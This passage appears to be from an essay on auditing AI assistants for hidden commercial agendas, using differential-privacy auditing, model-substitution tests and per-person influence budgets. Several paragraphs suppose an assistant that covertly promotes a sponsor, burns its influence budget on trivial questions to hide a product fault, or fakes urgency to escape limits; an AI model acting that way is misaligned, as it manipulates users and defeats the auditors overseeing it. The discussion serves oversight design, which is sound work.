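A difference of one standard error is weak evidence, and most auditors would want two or three. The cost is manageable. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking which model a company is really serving, used 200 requests for under $0.16, and at that price 2.5 million answers would cost about $2,000. But that covers only one question and one suspected bias, and the test requires two assistants that are identical in every other way. *API-TAIL* says that honest companies change the randomness setting, add penalties for repetition or insert default instructions, usually without saying so. Any of these could change how often an answer appears by much more than a tenth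 of a percentage point.

Auditors can at least avoid collecting more answers than they need. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025), González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and uses each new pair of answers to bet that the two versions differ by more than the promise allows. If the company is keeping its promise, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the auditor can stop and report a violation. On faulty privacy software, this cut the number of samples from 50,000 to a few hundred. The stake's growth rate depends on the square of the gap, though, so a gap ten times smaller can take about a hundred times as many answers. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a way to add early stopping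 to existing tests.

Training many pairs of assistants would be expensive. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski audit training with a single run. They flip a coin for each of many training examples to decide whether to include it, train once, and then guess the coin flips from the result. Under ε-differential privacy, the fraction of correct guesses can't be much higher than e^ε/(1 + e^ε). In a test on an image classifier, they found that ε was at least 1.8, while the proof guaranteed it was at most 4.

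An auditor could similarly plant a thousand small agendas in one assistant, flipping a coin for each type of product to decide which of two brands the assistant should favour. The auditor would then put the assistant behind the gate and guess the coin flips from its answers. If 600 of the 1,000 guesses were right, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the gate was letting through an ε of at least 0.30.

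*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains what this method misses. An agenda that affects only a few topics is hard to detect among the many that show no effect. If an assistant acts on its agendas in one run out of a hundred and is neutral otherwise, an auditor with a single run can expect to guess correctly only about 50.5% of the time. Effects can also hide one another. If an output depends only on whether the number of heads was odd or even, the auditor learns nothing from it about any single coin, although someone who knew all the other coins could work out the last one. These gaps matter because an auditor should worry about agendas that appear only with one kind of user or only when a lot of money is at stake.

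The company also has to serve the model that the auditor tested. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of answers to check whether two services run the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs only one token per request, but the service must reveal token probabilities. *API-TAIL* needs only the text and a copy of the model that the company says it is serving. It looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write, after allowing for legitimate differences in settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper model wrote one answer in ten, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. But it never detected the substitution in the setup with long replies where the substitute was the previous release, served from the developer's own platform. A version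 with a mild agenda would probably resemble the clean one even more closely.

### Whose account, and for how long

Privacy engineers have already had to choose what one privacy budget covers. Kifer, Messing and colleagues describe a table of web links that Facebook released to researchers. Its guarantee protected each action, such as one click or one "like", instead of everything a person had done. At ε = 0.001 per action, someone with 1,000 actions has an overall ε of about 1, and someone with 3,000 has about 3. Facebook chose a per-action value that gave 99% of users strong protection overall. For an assistant, a limit on each answer would protect occasional users well and the heaviest users poorly, and the heaviest users may be the ones who rely on it most. The 99% rule is also easy to distort, because adding 99 million empty accounts to a dataset of one million people would put every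 real person outside the protected 99%.

If each topic or year had its own influence budget, every new topic or year would bring a full budget, so these budgets would share the weakness of Apple's daily refill of the privacy budget. Topic budgets would also require someone to decide whether a chat about retirement counts as money, health or family.

Separate accounts for each assistant would let a company multiply its allowance by launching more assistants, just as advertisers can multiply theirs by pooling reports. Kifer, Messing and colleagues consider separate budgets for research groups that sign contracts not to share what they learn. Such contracts wouldn't help here, because ten assistants can push users in the same direction without communicating. An account for each company would stop companies from multiplying their allowances this way, but a sponsor could still get three allowances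 by paying three companies. The account would have to belong to whoever's agenda the assistants are promoting, and the gatekeeper may not know who that is.

One account for everything a person hears from any assistant avoids these loopholes, but someone could use it up deliberately. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for the advertising budgets that browsers keep, deals with attackers who set up many websites to exhaust a shared budget so that honest sites can no longer measure anything. It ties use of the budget to real actions by the user on different sites. A company could similarly attack a shared influence account by having its assistant make extravagant recommendations until its rivals' assistants had no budget left. An assistant could also exhaust its own budget to protect its sponsor. If the sponsor's product had a serious fault, the assistant could use up the budget on trivial questions,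 so that the user got the reference model's vaguer answer when they finally asked about the product.

When the budget runs out, the user would normally get the reference model's answers instead. That hardly matters for recipes, but it matters much more to someone with an unusual illness, because the assistant's advice is likely to differ most from the reference model's in such cases, and the budget would run out soonest. A gatekeeper could exempt emergencies, but an assistant with an agenda would then have a reason to make questions look urgent.

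Kifer, Messing and colleagues count the size of the budget and how to divide it among the most important policy decisions in any such system. One method is to pick a harmful event, estimate its probability p without the influence, and choose an ε for which e^ε × p is still tolerable. They warn that nobody can list every harmful event in advance.

The company that sells an assistant currently decides how far its recommendations can move, although, as Park notes, the customer's managers remain responsible for the decisions. A vendor that set its own influence budget would have good reason to choose a large one. A regulator would face the same pressure for accuracy that the Census Bureau faced.

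### What laws and companies limit now

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added to its Frontier Safety Framework a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers changes in people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with a model. OpenAI, however, had removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked by its Preparedness Framework that April.

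None of these caps an assistant's total influence on one person or one election, and no law or company policy seems to. The AI Act bans certain techniques and Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model can do, so a long series of mild, honest-sounding pushes wouldn't count under either.

Research has gone a little further. Velez and colleagues measured the effects of covert argument over eight weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports Or Zamir, one of the three researchers behind consensus sampling. Their guarantee for that method covers one prompt at a time, and they list extending it to repeated interactions as future work.
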